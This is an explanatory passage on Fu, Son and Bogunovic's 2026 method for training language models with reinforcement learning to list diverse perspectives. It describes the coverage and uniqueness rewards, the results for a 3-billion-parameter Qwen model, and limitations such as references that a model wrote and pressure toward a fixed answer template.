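Developers who want Overton pluralism need variety within each answer, not between answers. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train for this directly. The model's answer consists of a list of perspectives followed by a summary, and its reward has three parts:

- coverage, the share of a set of reference perspectives that the list matches;
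- uniqueness, the share of the listed perspectives that remain after merging near-duplicates;
- a small reward for following the format.

If a list of five perspectives matches three of six references and contains two near-duplicates, its coverage is 0.5 and its uniqueness is 0.8. A text-similarity model matches perspectives to references. Fu and colleagues found that it often matched several perspectives to the same reference, partly because the texts shared words with the question. They now hide common words from the prompt and accept a match only if each text is the other's closest counterpart, and each text can be matched only once.

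Because the training uses GRPO, it penalizes the model's own answers when they leave out more perspectives or are more repetitive than others in their group.

A separate classifier scored how well each answer covered the reference perspectives, using questions the models had not seen in training. The average score for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 16.6 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 when the prompt asked for multiple perspectives, and 46.7 after training. Prompting alone therefore produced about a third of the gain. The trained model also scored 19 percent higher than a system that merges answers from several models adapted to different communities. Its coverage score fell from 54.6 on questions with five reference perspectives to 42.3 on those with ten, so it may still omit the less obvious perspectives.

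A language model wrote most of the references that Fu and colleagues call human perspectives, and people only reviewed them. The team also had a language model add more when a question had fewer than five references. A position that no model generated can't earn any reward for coverage, however many people hold it. The references are general considerations, such as values or duties, and may not match the positions people take in a particular dispute.

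The method also makes answers more alike in form. Each perspective must follow the template "In the perspective of", followed by a name and an explanation, and answers that depart from it lose reward. A first-person defense of current access written in dialect would score badly even if it argued the position better than a list entry.
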